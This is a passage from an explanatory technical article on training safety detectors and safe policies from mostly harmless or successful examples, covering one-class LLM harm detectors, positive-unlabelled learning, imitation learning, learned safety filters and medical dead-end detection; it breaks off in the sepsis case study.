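Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, ran a one-class detector on harmless text from new sources. Their detector uses the language model's internal activations at the last token (roughly, the last word) of the model's reply, instead of a separate encoder.

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts these activations into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Similar texts tend to share their active features. In one of the models, a median of 22 dimensions captured 90% of the variation within a group of similar texts. This is the "local sparsity" of the title, and it matters because distances in thousands of dimensions are usually a poor guide to which texts are unusual.

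The simpler form of the detector sorts the safe texts into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps only the 25 to 400 features that are active most often. It scores a new text by adding up the differences between the text's features and those of the nearest cluster's centre. The other form trains a small correction to the autoencoder for each cluster and measures how badly the corrected autoencoder reconstructs the text.

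On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the simpler form averaged an AUROC of 0.904 and the other averaged 0.909. The older scores did almost as well on the raw activations, with 0.903 for a Gaussian mixture and 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance. A plain classifier trained on labelled harm scored between 0.972 and 0.993. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to not assuming that the builder knows what harm will look like. The gap is much wider at a 5% false-alarm rate, where the classifier caught 90% to 96% of harmful cases and the simpler detector caught 26% to 68%.

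These numbers are lower than the best results in Trust the Typical, but they probably better predict performance on real traffic. The safe data here include the harmless parts of the harm benchmarks, so recognising the source of a text helps the detector less. It still helps a little, because the safe data also include mathematics, code and exam questions.

Chen and colleagues write that they use "no unsafe labels at any point", which is true only of fitting the detector. Labels come in at three places:

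- **The safe training data.** Part of it consists of items from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements. Somebody had to separate the safe items from the harmful ones first.
- **The settings.** Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and features by AUROC, which requires harmful examples.
- **The calibration.** An optional last step uses 1% of the harmful data. This sounds tiny, but the harmful data contain about 314,000 items, so it means roughly 3,100 labelled harmful examples.

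The calibration matters because a detector can flag more harmless text when that text comes from a new source. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe texts, then tested two collections of harmless text from outside the training data. The simpler detector flagged between 12% and 92% of these new texts, depending on the language model. When they were included among the safe cases, the AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, which was worse than guessing for three of the six models.

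The calibration gives each cluster c its own slope and offset, so a score s becomes a_c·s + b_c. Harmful texts and new harmless texts both look unusual, but they tend to fall into different clusters. Depending on the language model, half of the harmful texts fell into 2 to 9 clusters and half of the new harmless texts into 1 to 3, and these two groups of clusters never overlapped. A few labels per cluster are therefore enough to raise the scores in one group and lower them in the other.

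With the 1% samples of harmful and new harmless texts, the AUROC rose to at least 0.96 for both forms of the detector, and false alarms on the new harmless text fell to at most 4.1%. With only about ten harmful examples, the simpler detector reached an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.89. Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend one-class detectors as stand-alone replacements for supervised ones.

### Burritos and biased examples

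A detector can only flag bad outputs, but a builder might prefer a system that produces good ones. In the mid-2010s, the AI safety theorist Jessica Taylor proposed a way to build such a system from safe examples in her blog post *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. Her running example is a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom and has only seen normal burritos. Some arrangements of atoms are poisonous or worse, and nobody can list them all.

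The machine first learns a distribution b over normal burritos. It can only make some of them, so it draws from another distribution f. Taylor measures how far f strays from normal in "bits of unnaturalness", the largest value over all burritos x of

log₂(f(x) / b(x)).

If the machine draws from b but keeps only the burritos it can make, and it can make only one in a thousand of the normal ones, each one it keeps becomes a thousand times as likely as before, a difference of about 10 bits.

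Unnaturalness limits expected harm without requiring any examples of harm. If f has u bits of unnaturalness, no burrito is more than 2ᵘ times as likely under f as under b. For any non-negative measure of harm, the expected harm under f is therefore at most 2ᵘ times the expected harm under b. At 10 bits, the machine's expected harm is at most 1,024 times that of ordinary cooking. Whether this is acceptable depends on the expected harm of ordinary cooking, including harm from disasters too rare to appear in a sample of normal burritos.

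Taylor herself lists several problems. Every new method of making burritos produces arrangements that are unlikely under b, so the machine may be unable to do anything useful. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, because ten independent burritos at 1 bit each amount to 10 bits. Taylor worries that a long series of individually normal burritos could carry a dangerous message.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that the examples themselves may be biased. Suppose a burst of cosmic rays has made all the example burritos slightly radioactive, so the machine learns that burritos are radioactive. Later the radiation fades, and normal burritos no longer match the examples. Some of the examples also contained bits of tin foil, so the machine has learned that a little metal is acceptable. It could therefore fill a burrito with microscopic machines that restore the radioactivity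 by filtering out ordinary carbon. By Taylor's measure, this burrito could be more natural than a real one.

A text detector can make the same mistake as in the story. If all its safe examples are instructions to a chatbot, it treats being an instruction as part of being safe. It then rates a harmless tweet as more unusual than a harmful instruction. The results on OffensEval and XSTest are what one would expect from such a detector.

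Adding examples of bad burritos may not solve the problem. A reader commenting on another blog post, *Communicating concepts in value learning*, argued that the task would probably fail even with millions of acceptable and millions of unacceptable examples, because they could not cover most of what a capable machine could build. This objection is weaker for a filter, which mostly handles text that people write.

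### Learning from unlabelled records

A sample of real traffic avoids some of this bias because it contains harmless tweets as well as hateful ones. The tweets are unlabelled, but a collection of known safe records partly makes up for the missing labels.

Let π be the class prior, here the share of unlabelled records that are safe. Write S for the labelled safe records, U for the unlabelled ones and H for the harmful ones, which the builder cannot pick out. For any set of records, let ℓ_safe be the classifier's average loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure answers) if the right answer is always "safe", and ℓ_harm its average loss if the right answer is always "harmful". The builder wants to minimise the overall loss

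R = π·ℓ_safe(S) + (1 − π)·ℓ_harm(H).

The second term seems out of reach without harmful examples. But the unlabelled records are a mixture of safe and harmful ones, so

ℓ_harm(U) = π·ℓ_harm(S) + (1 − π)·ℓ_harm(H).

Rearranging this gives the missing term, and the overall loss becomes

R = π·ℓ_safe(S) + [ℓ_harm(U) − π·ℓ_harm(S)].

The builder treats every unlabelled record as harmful, then subtracts the loss that the safe ones among them must have contributed. On average, this estimate equals the true loss, even though no harmful record is labelled. Du Plessis and colleagues published the method in 2014 and 2015.

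With a flexible classifier such as a large neural network, the bracketed term can become negative, even though the loss on harmful records that it estimates cannot. Suppose π is 0.98 and the network has memorised the labelled safe records. It classifies them as safe so confidently that ℓ_harm(S) is 5.0, while ℓ_harm(U) is 4.5. The bracketed term is then 4.5 − 0.98 × 5.0 = −0.4. Further training would push it lower, because more memorising appears to reduce the loss.

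In 2017, Kiryo and colleagues proposed a correction that replaces the bracket with

max(0, ℓ_harm(U) − π·ℓ_harm(S)),

so that the network gains nothing by driving the estimate below zero.

### How much harm does the filter catch?

The same subtraction can estimate the miss rate of any filter, including a one-class detector, without any labelled harmful records. Suppose a filter flags 3.5% of known safe records and 5% of unlabelled ones, or 500 out of 10,000. Those 500 include 3.5% of the safe records among the 10,000, and the rest must be harmful.

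| Share of unlabelled records that are safe | Harmful records | Flags on safe records | Flags on harmful records | Share of harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 346.5 | 153.5 | 154% (impossible) |
| 98% | 200 | 343 | 157 | 79% |
| 97% | 300 | 339.5 | 160.5 | 54% |
| 95% | 500 | 332.5 | 167.5 | 34% |

The filter cannot catch more harmful records than there are, so a prior of 99% is impossible. The highest possible prior is about 98.4%, which means that at least 1.6% of the records are harmful. The builder knows fairly well how many harmful records the filter catches (about 160) but not how many it misses. The filter catches four-fifths of the harmful records if the prior is 98%, but only about half if it is 97%.

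Some methods estimate the prior from the same two sets of records by finding a kind of record that is nearly always safe and comparing how common it is in each set. If no harmful records are of this kind, the prior is its share of the unlabelled set divided by its share of the safe set. If harm can look like anything safe, every kind will include some harmful records. The method then overestimates the share of safe records, and the filter appears to catch more of the harm than it does. Alternatively, a person can label a random sample of the unlabelled records. With a prior of 98%, a sample of 500 would contain only about ten harmful records, so the estimate would be rough, and the person would have to read harmful material.

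Small errors in the flag rates also matter. With 10,000 unlabelled records, the 5% figure has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. At a prior of 98%, an error of that size moves the estimated share of harm caught by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

### When the labelled cases are not a random sample

All of these formulas assume that the labelled safe records are a random sample of the safe records in the unlabelled set. In practice they often are not:

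- Moderators may label the obvious cases and skip the doubtful ones.
- The safe records may come from a different source, as they would if a builder combined chatbot instructions with unlabelled social media posts.
- They may be older than the unlabelled records, so that new slang or a new treatment appears only in the latter.
- In a hospital, the "safe" records may be those of patients who recovered, who were less ill to begin with.

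In each case, the subtraction removes too few of the safe records that resemble harm or are new, and those left over are counted as harm. Suppose that the filter in the example flags 4% of the safe records in the unlabelled set, but the builder measured 3.5% because the labelled ones were easier. At a prior of 98%, the filter catches 54% of the harm, although the calculation gives 79%. A classifier trained this way also learns to flag harmless but unfamiliar records, which was the weakness of the one-class detector. The best protection is to label records drawn at random from the traffic that the filter will screen.

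A robotics method shows how easily the assumption fails. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* trains a risk predictor on demonstrations that contain a few safety violations. If a violation follows within the length of one skill (a short sequence of actions), the method labels the situation and the skill as unsafe. It leaves all other pairs unlabelled, because a choice that leads to no immediate violation may still have come close to causing one.

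The labelled class in this method is therefore the harmful one, so the method needs a few examples of failure. To use safe labels instead, a builder would swap the two classes in the formulas. The training loss is the corrected estimate, which is allowed to fall slightly below zero. Before each move, the robot's planner samples skills, keeps those with the lowest predicted risk, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times. In simulated robot tasks, the method reportedly did better than earlier approaches to safe learning.

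However, its labelled pairs are only those just before a violation, not a random sample of the risky ones. A risky choice that leads to a violation a little later always stays unlabelled, so the predictor may well underestimate slower dangers. That might not matter much for a robot that can correct itself at the next step, but it would for a drug that takes hours to act.

### Choosing between a one-class detector and unlabelled data

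Sometimes the builder cannot collect unlabelled examples, and a one-class detector is the only one of the two methods available. For example, the law may forbid keeping a sample of uploads that could contain CSAM, and a new dosing system has no records of its own.

If the builder has unlabelled records, the choice between a one-class detector and positive-unlabelled learning depends on what the harm looks like. A one-class detector suits harm that looks unusual, such as a dose far outside normal practice or a corrupted sensor reading. It is a poor choice for implied hate, or for a dose slightly too high for a particular patient, because these resemble safe cases. Positive-unlabelled learning has a better chance of catching these if the unlabelled set contains enough of them and the encoder picks up the difference. It also needs labelled safe examples from the same traffic and a believable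 range for the prior, which is the share of traffic that is safe. If the builder can only say that this share is between 90% and 99.9%, the method can still rank records by suspicion, but its estimate of how much harm it misses is of little use.

It often makes sense to use both. The builder can fit a one-class detector to the safe records, run it on harmless text from new sources, and discard it if it flags much of that text. Otherwise, the builder can run it on the unlabelled records and calculate the share of harm caught for the lowest and highest plausible priors. If the builder already has a few harmful examples and may lawfully keep them, Chen and colleagues' results suggest using them to calibrate the detector, since about ten examples improved detection on every model they tried.

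## Train an agent from demonstrations that never fail

Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a task by a person or system for the policy to copy. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the policy like a classifier, with each recorded situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the right answer. Nobody has to fail to produce the data. But the policy's actions change the situations it will face next, so it can get into trouble that the demonstrations do not cover. Successful runs contain few situations in which something has already gone wrong, so the policy gets little practice at recovering and may not learn what to avoid. A builder can try to infer limits from what demonstrators avoided, invent failures, or ask people to judge imagined ones.

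### How small errors grow

Suppose a dosing policy gives the dose a physician would give in 99% of the situations that arise when physicians choose the doses. Its first wrong dose may move the patient's blood pressure to a level that is rare in its training records. The policy has few examples to copy at that level, so it is more likely to give another wrong dose, which takes the patient even further from the situations in the records.

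In a simple worst case, the policy never recovers, and every dose after the first mistake is also wrong. If the error rate is ε per hour, the chance that the dose in hour t is wrong is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding up these chances over T hours gives the expected number of wrong doses. With ε = 1%:

| Hours of treatment (T) | Wrong doses if mistakes do not spread (εT) | Wrong doses if the policy never recovers | Upper bound (εT²) |
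|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 48 | 0.48 | 10.1 | 23 |
| 96 | 0.96 | 34.7 | 92 |

Doubling the length of treatment almost quadruples the number of wrong doses. The last column is a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states it for any task in which each step costs between 0 and 1. If a policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert meets, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most εT². For some tasks, the extra cost does grow with the square of the length. In one example, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. It makes about one mistake per 100 items if it always receives the correct previous item, but about 29 if it uses its own predictions.

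Collecting more demonstrations lowers the error rate ε, but under the same bound, halving ε allows a task only about 1.4 times as long.

Many real tasks are more forgiving, because an expert who took over after a mistake could put it right. Let u be the most that any single mistake would then add to the cost. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uεT if ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples of those situations:

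1. Train a policy on the expert's runs.
2. Let the policy perform the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new policy and repeat.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless. In a hospital, step 2 would mean giving patients the wrong doses. The expert can keep control for part of each run, but the policy then reaches fewer of the situations the algorithm needs to record.

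*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions about the task, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in error, even when an expert answers its every question. DAgger is useful when mistakes are recoverable and the builder can tolerate the policy making them.

### Inferring constraints from detours

If a demonstrator doesn't take a shorter or better-rewarded route, something probably forbids it. Suppose a hospital porter pushes a trolley across the grid below, one cell at a time, without moving diagonally. A robot has to learn the job by watching the porter.

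| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | visited | visited | visited | visited | visited |
| **B** | start | ? | ? | ? | goal |
| **C** | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The straight route along row B takes four moves. The porter instead goes up to row A, along it and down to the goal, which takes six. If the porter knows the ward and wants to arrive quickly, at least one of B2, B3 and B4 must be off limits, but the run does not show which. It gives no information about row C, because going that way would also have taken six moves. The eight unvisited cells allow 256 possible sets of forbidden cells, and this run rules out only the 32 in which B2, B3 and B4 are all allowed.

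More runs can narrow this down. If another run goes through B2 before turning up to row A, and a third comes back down through B4, the forbidden cell must be B3. Runs along row A can't settle whether row C is blocked, however many there are. If porters chose at random between equally long routes, ten runs that all avoided row C would be strong evidence that something blocks it. But the porters may just be in the habit of using row A.

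The inference also depends on how efficient the porters are. Suppose the builder initially sees a 20% chance that something blocks the short route, and thinks porters take a detour one time in ten even when it is clear. One detour raises the chance of a blockage to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%. Three detours raise it to 99.6% if the porters chose independently, but raise it much less if they all learned the route from the same colleague.

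Even when the robot can infer with certainty that the porter is avoiding B3, it cannot infer how bad it would be to go there. The porter took two extra moves to avoid B3, so crossing it must be at least as bad as making those moves. Either a wet floor or a patient on a stretcher could explain the detour.

The most serious gap in constraint inference is that it can miss limits so obvious that no demonstrator was tempted to cross them. Physicians have no reason to give ten times the usual dose of a vasopressor, so their records never show them going out of their way to avoid it. A trained policy might give that dose, for example if its reward depends only on blood pressure in the next hour.

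To use the method, the builder has to know what the demonstrators wanted, which alternatives they had and how reliably they chose the best one. This is harder to know in a hospital than in a grid world. A physician may withhold a drug to avoid harm, or because the hospital has run out of it. The learner must also use the clues in the demonstrations, which Zhou and Li's grid-crossing agent failed to do.

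### Safety filters learned from recorded runs

Sometimes the builder already knows what counts as failure and can measure how close each situation is to it, but still has to work out how early the agent must react. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a safety filter, which corrects another controller's actions when they would lead to danger.

The builder supplies a function ℓ that is negative in a failure and positive otherwise. For a vehicle, ℓ can be the distance to the edge of an obstacle. Distance alone is too optimistic, because a vehicle may already be unable to turn away in time. The filter therefore learns a barrier function B, which also takes the future into account:

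B(now) = min{ℓ(now), the highest B(next) that any action can reach}.

Suppose the vehicle is 0.5 units from an obstacle. Driving straight leads to a situation where B is −0.1, and turning leads to one where B is 0.2. The current value of B is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.2. If turning also led to −0.1, B would be −0.1 now, because a crash would be unavoidable even from 0.5 units away.

The recorded runs show only the results of actions that were taken, so the learner can't look up the best action. Tayal and colleagues replace the maximum with expectile regression, a kind of averaging that penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. At a setting of 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. This pushes the estimate towards the best outcomes in the data without relying on actions that nobody tried.

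When the controller proposes an action, the filter changes it as little as possible while keeping B from falling too fast. The closer B is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. The calculation requires a model of how actions change the situation, and a second network learns this model from the same runs.

In a simulated vehicle task with one obstacle, the filter kept 98.3% of episodes safe, compared with about 92% to 94% for three earlier filters. Behaviour cloning without a filter kept only 48.9% safe, but this is a weak baseline because the cloned policy was imitating the random steering in its training data.

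The data were not restricted to safe runs either. Tayal and colleagues spread the starting positions evenly over the whole area, and the obstacle covers about 3% of it, so some runs must have begun inside the obstacle. If every recorded situation were safe, ℓ would always be positive, and the equation would never make B negative in any of them. The filter could still slow the vehicle down near the obstacle, but it could not learn from the data where a collision becomes unavoidable. Any negative value of B elsewhere would be extrapolated.

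The filter protects only against the failures that ℓ measures. A dosing filter that monitors only blood pressure would not prevent kidney damage. Tayal and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has formally verified the learned barrier and that they did not train it for worst-case disturbances.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) argue that an agent needs demonstrations that break the constraints on purpose as well as safe ones. Their agent learns a "safe set" of situations and uses it to restrict its exploration. In one navigation task, with fewer than 125 demonstrations, it often failed to reach the goal. Each failure made the safe set smaller, until almost every move seemed unsafe and the agent stayed where it had started. Counting only safety violations would not have revealed this problem, because an agent that never moves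 commits none. Deleting the latest episodes from the agent's memory when results were poor fixed it, and 25 demonstrations were then enough.

### Learning the order of a task

Some failures come from doing things in the wrong order. A robot that hands over a medicine before checking the patient's name has made this kind of mistake, even though each action is fine on its own. LATMOS, a method from Zhan and colleagues, learns from successful runs which sequences of actions complete a task.

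LATMOS imitates a finite automaton, a simple machine with states and rules for moving between them. In the medicine example, the states might be "nothing done", "name checked" and "medicine given", and the last would count as success only if the machine reached it through the second. Writing such rules by hand is laborious, and camera images are not the discrete symbols that an automaton reads. LATMOS therefore uses one neural network to summarise each image, another to track progress, and a third to estimate the probability that the sequence so far is correct. Its examples of failure are the sequences described earlier, which begin correctly and continue at random.

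On artificial tasks with known rules, the best version classified every test sequence correctly. When the test included steps between states that had not appeared in training, its accuracy fell to 86%. On videos of people doing tasks such as cooking and repairing bicycles, accuracy ranged from 68% to 91%, depending on the network that summarised the input.

The video results probably make the method look better than it is. The videos show successful runs, so the failures in the test were presumably random continuations too. Zhan and colleagues describe two nearly identical frames, one of a cook adding salt and the other of a cook adding sugar. A model could reliably reject random continuations and still miss a swap like this.

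LATMOS might also reject a correct but unfamiliar way of doing the task, because its training treats random departures from the demonstrations as failures. Zhan and colleagues have not yet tested it on a real robot.

### Computing failures with a model checker

If the builder has a mathematical model of how the world responds to actions, a program can search it for failures. Zhou and Li's method, whose results on a small grid appeared earlier, alternates between a learner and a model checker:

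1. The learner proposes a policy that resembles the expert's runs.
2. The checker calculates the probability that this policy breaks a written safety rule. If the probability is within the limit, the policy joins a list of safe candidates.
3. Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample, which is a set of failing paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit. If the limit is 5%, three paths with probabilities of 3%, 1.5% and 1% are enough.
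4. The learner looks for rewards that separate the expert from the candidates and the candidates from the failing paths. It then derives the best policy for those rewards, and the checker examines it.

In step 4, the learner tries to make the following quantity large even for the candidates and failing paths that are hardest to separate:

k · (expert's score − candidate's score) + (1 − k) · (candidate's score − failing paths' score).

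The weight k starts at 1, which is pure imitation. After each unsafe policy, the learner lowers k to put more emphasis on avoiding the failures. After a safe one, it resets k to 1 and uses the weight that worked as the new minimum.

The procedure has to start from a safe policy, but that policy need not be useful. On the grid, it could stay in the first cell forever. Zhou and Li prove that the final policy satisfies the safety rule and is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy was.

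They also tried the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. Failure meant that the pole leaned at least 20 degrees while the cart was at least 0.3 units off centre on the same side. The learner received 2,000 demonstrations, all lasting the full 200 steps without a failure.

| Policy | Calculated risk of failure | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 49.1% | 165 |
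| Risk limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Risk limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Risk limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 |

As on the grid, flawless demonstrations produced a dangerous policy, and computed failures made it much safer. A moderate limit on risk reduced performance somewhat, and a strict one reduced it much more.

The last row shows that the results depend heavily on how the rule is worded. The safest policy lets the pole fall before the cart has moved far, which the rule allows because it forbids leaning only when the cart is also off centre. A dosing rule that forbids overdoses but not withholding treatment would have the same flaw.

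The guarantee also applies only to the model, which Zhou and Li built from sampled data instead of giving the learner the cart's equations of motion. The risks in the table are therefore calculated from this model, whereas the step counts come from running the policies on the simulated cart. As with a simulated patient, the checker can't find failures that the model leaves out. Sampling how patients respond to dangerous doses would improve the model but bring back the original problem of collecting harmful data.

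### Turning good driving into bad driving

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found a way to invent failures without searching a complete model of the world. In *ChauffeurNet*, they trained a driving policy at Waymo, a self-driving car company. Behaviour cloning could not handle complex situations, even with 30 million examples.

Bansal and colleagues therefore perturbed the recorded driving, shifting the car from its real course so that some of the altered runs led to collisions or left the road. They then trained the model with penalties for these events as well as for differences from the human driver. The resulting model handled complex situations in simulation and also drove a real car. When they removed their changes one at a time, they found that each was important.

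Perturbation produces failures and puts the policy in situations slightly off the expert's course. Behaviour cloning lacks examples of these situations, and DAgger can collect them only by letting the policy make mistakes. The invented failures start close to good driving, so they teach the policy more than random continuations would.

The negative-aware planning method of 2026 still generates artificial failures near the expert's path, and both it and ChauffeurNet miss failures that the builder did not plan for. With ChauffeurNet, the builder must choose the perturbations and write a penalty for each kind of bad event. If nobody thinks to count blocking an ambulance as a failure, no perturbed run will teach the policy to avoid it.

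The approach is also easier to use for driving than for drug dosing. A program can move a car half a metre in a recording and use geometry to check whether it now overlaps another car. If it changes a recorded dose, it needs a model of the patient to predict what would have happened next.

### Asking people about imagined failures

People can often recognise a failure that they could not have described in advance. ReQueST, the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, uses this ability to find out what an agent should avoid. It works in a loop:

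1. A generative model learns from recorded runs how situations begin and how actions change them. It can then produce runs that never took place.
2. A search program uses this model to find imagined runs that are worth asking about.
3. A person labels each step of these runs as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A reward model learns to predict the labels. The loop returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.

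A planner then chooses the agent's actions by using the generative model to predict what will happen and the reward model to score it.

The search in step 2 looks for four kinds of run. It looks for runs on which the networks that make up the reward model disagree most, and for runs unlike any that the person has already labelled. It also looks for the runs with the highest predicted reward, because some of them may be bad runs that the model overrates. The fourth kind is the runs with the lowest predicted reward, which supply extra examples of danger. In a car-racing game, leaving out this fourth kind worsened the results most.

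The search has to balance usefulness against realism. It maximises

usefulness + λ · log(probability of the run under the generative model).

With a small λ, the search can find strange but very informative runs that a person may not understand, while a large λ produces realistic runs that may never come near a failure.

In the navigation experiment mentioned earlier, the reward model recognised unsafe states the agent had never visited. The map was a square with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. During training, the agent started close to the goal, so it rarely came near the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap. Agents that had asked only about real runs did not learn to recognise any unsafe states and failed 75% of their test runs, while the ReQueST agent never entered the trap.

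This shows that the idea can work, but the test was easy. The researchers wrote the laws of motion by hand instead of having the program learn them. They also set λ to zero, which let the program query any point on the map, and they used a program that knew the right answers in place of a person. In the car-racing game, unrestricted queries were incomprehensible, so the researchers allowed only runs that were possible under the generative model. When they tested the navigation agent from its usual starting point, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse.

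In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the method a harder test with real people. Their agent saw a simulated arena through a camera and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall. Rahtz and colleagues used their 15,000 runs to train a network to predict future camera images. Errors can compound here too, because a small mistake in one predicted image can spoil the next. The researchers therefore trained the network to predict several steps ahead, so that longer imagined runs stayed coherent.

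Contractors spent another ten hours judging imagined clips. They drew a curve instead of choosing labels. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and became negative when the agent was near the edge. They first judged 500 clips of random behaviour. The program then generated 200 more with especially high or low predicted reward.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent by trial and error. Most of the remaining falls were accidents the contractors had while exploring, and Rahtz and colleagues think more careful contractors could have avoided nearly all of them.

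They also removed every run that contained a fall, trained a new prediction network on the rest, and collected new judgements of the clips it produced. The final agent was about as safe as before. Among these methods, this one gives the best evidence that an agent can learn to avoid a failure from safe runs alone.

The method probably worked because the contractors marked danger before the failure happened. The network only had to show the edge getting closer, not what a fall looks like, because the contractors already knew what lay beyond the edge. Rahtz and colleagues say they assume only that a person can recognise when a run contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one.

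The same assumption limits the method. If the generative model's training data contains no ice, the model will not generate a car skidding on it, and nobody can label the skid as unsafe. Some failures would also look harmless in a short clip even if the model produced them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* gives sequential drug treatments as an example of a task that people may be unable to judge. A physician could immediately reject a generated tenfold overdose, but might accept a series of slightly excessive doses whose harm appears only days later. To learn about that kind of harm, the builder needs records of what happened to real patients.

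## Learn from harm already on record

Hospital records show which patients died and what treatments they had received. A system can learn from these records which situations and treatments tend to come before a death, but learning which treatments caused one is much harder.

### Learning from a fixed archive

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error. In a hospital, the reward could be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns only from a fixed set of records, without trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives health care as an example, because letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable.

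Many offline methods estimate a value Q for each treatment in each situation. With the survival reward, Q is the patient's chance of surviving if they get this treatment now and the best available treatment at every later step. The method works backwards from the outcomes:

Q(now, treatment) = the average of [reward + the highest Q(next, any treatment)] over what may happen next.

Choosing the highest estimate tends to overstate the value of a treatment. Suppose a patient could get any of 25 treatments, each with a true survival rate of 70%, but there are so few records of each that the estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 25 estimates will then be about 90% on average. The policy picks that treatment, and the learning method uses the 90% to estimate the value of the preceding situation.

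An ordinary reinforcement learner would try the treatment, find that patients did no better than usual, and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets this correction, so its errors build up from step to step. The errors are largest for treatments with few records, so the policy tends to favour those treatments. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated robot in which performance first improved and then fell sharply as training continued. More data generally did not prevent the fall.

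One remedy is to keep the policy close to what clinicians did, and another is to lower the estimates wherever the records are thin. Levine and colleagues point out that requiring the policy to match how often clinicians chose each action can be stricter than necessary. If clinicians gave the best treatment to one patient in ten, a large archive contains plenty of cases, but a policy that matched them would also give it rarely. It may be enough to rule out treatments that clinicians never gave and let the policy choose among the rest, although no remedy will find the best treatment if nobody ever gave it.

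A builder can also ask a narrower question. Kalimouttou and colleagues studied a yes-or-no choice about vasopressin, so they had many recorded cases of each answer. Setting the doses of two drugs, as Zou and colleagues do, could be more useful on a ward, but it divides the records among many more options.

### Dead-ends

A learner needs less information to reject a bad treatment than to find the best one. It can reject a treatment once it has enough records of that treatment going badly, without knowing how all the alternatives would turn out, as it must to find the best. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) built a method called Dead-end Discovery on this idea in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*.

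A dead-end is a situation from which the patient will die whatever anyone does, although death may still be hours or days away. The method trains two networks to estimate two values for each treatment:

- **The death value, Q_D.** The reward is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. Without its minus sign, Q_D is the lowest chance of death that anyone could achieve after this treatment.
- **The recovery value, Q_R.** The reward is +1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Q_R is the highest achievable chance of recovery.

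Fatemi and colleagues prove that the lowest chance of death is the sum of three parts: the chance of dying at once, the chance of entering a dead-end, and the chance of dying later despite the best care. They then cap how often a policy may choose a treatment:

share of the time the policy chooses the treatment ≤ 1 + Q_D.

If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end at least 80% of the time, 1 + Q_D is at most 0.2, so the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

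In an invented case, a treatment can lead to immediate death, a dead-end, or a stable condition in which 10% of patients die even with the best care.

| Treatment | Immediate death | Dead-end | Stable | Lowest chance of death | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 82% | 18% |
| B | 0% | 10% | 90% | 19% | 81% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 90% |

For treatment A, the calculation is 0.10 + 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.82. The network can learn which situations are dead-ends without anyone labelling them, because every recorded course from a dead-end finishes in death. It learns a value of −1 for those situations and carries that value back to the treatments that lead to them.

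The cap is a weak safeguard. A policy could give A to 18% of these patients and still comply, even though C is far safer. In a dead-end, no policy can comply, because every cap is 0 and the policy has to choose something. These weaknesses matter less if the values are only used to warn clinicians, as Fatemi and colleagues intend.

If every hospital stay ends in either death or recovery, the lowest chance of death and the highest chance of recovery add up to 1, so Q_R would be redundant if the estimates were perfect. In practice, Q_R serves as a check on errors in the other network, and the system raises a flag only when both values look bad.

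Fatemi and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid with a zone where the agent drifts towards a "death gate" whatever it does. They stopped training early, so the learned values still had errors, but thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most of the dead-end cells from the rest.

### What the intensive-care flags mean

The main test used records of 19,611 patients with sepsis at a Boston hospital, 1,881 of whom died. For every four-hour period, the records listed 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. Because deaths were rare, Fatemi and colleagues supplemented every training batch of 62 ordinary steps with two final steps from patients who died. They set aside a fifth of the patients for testing.

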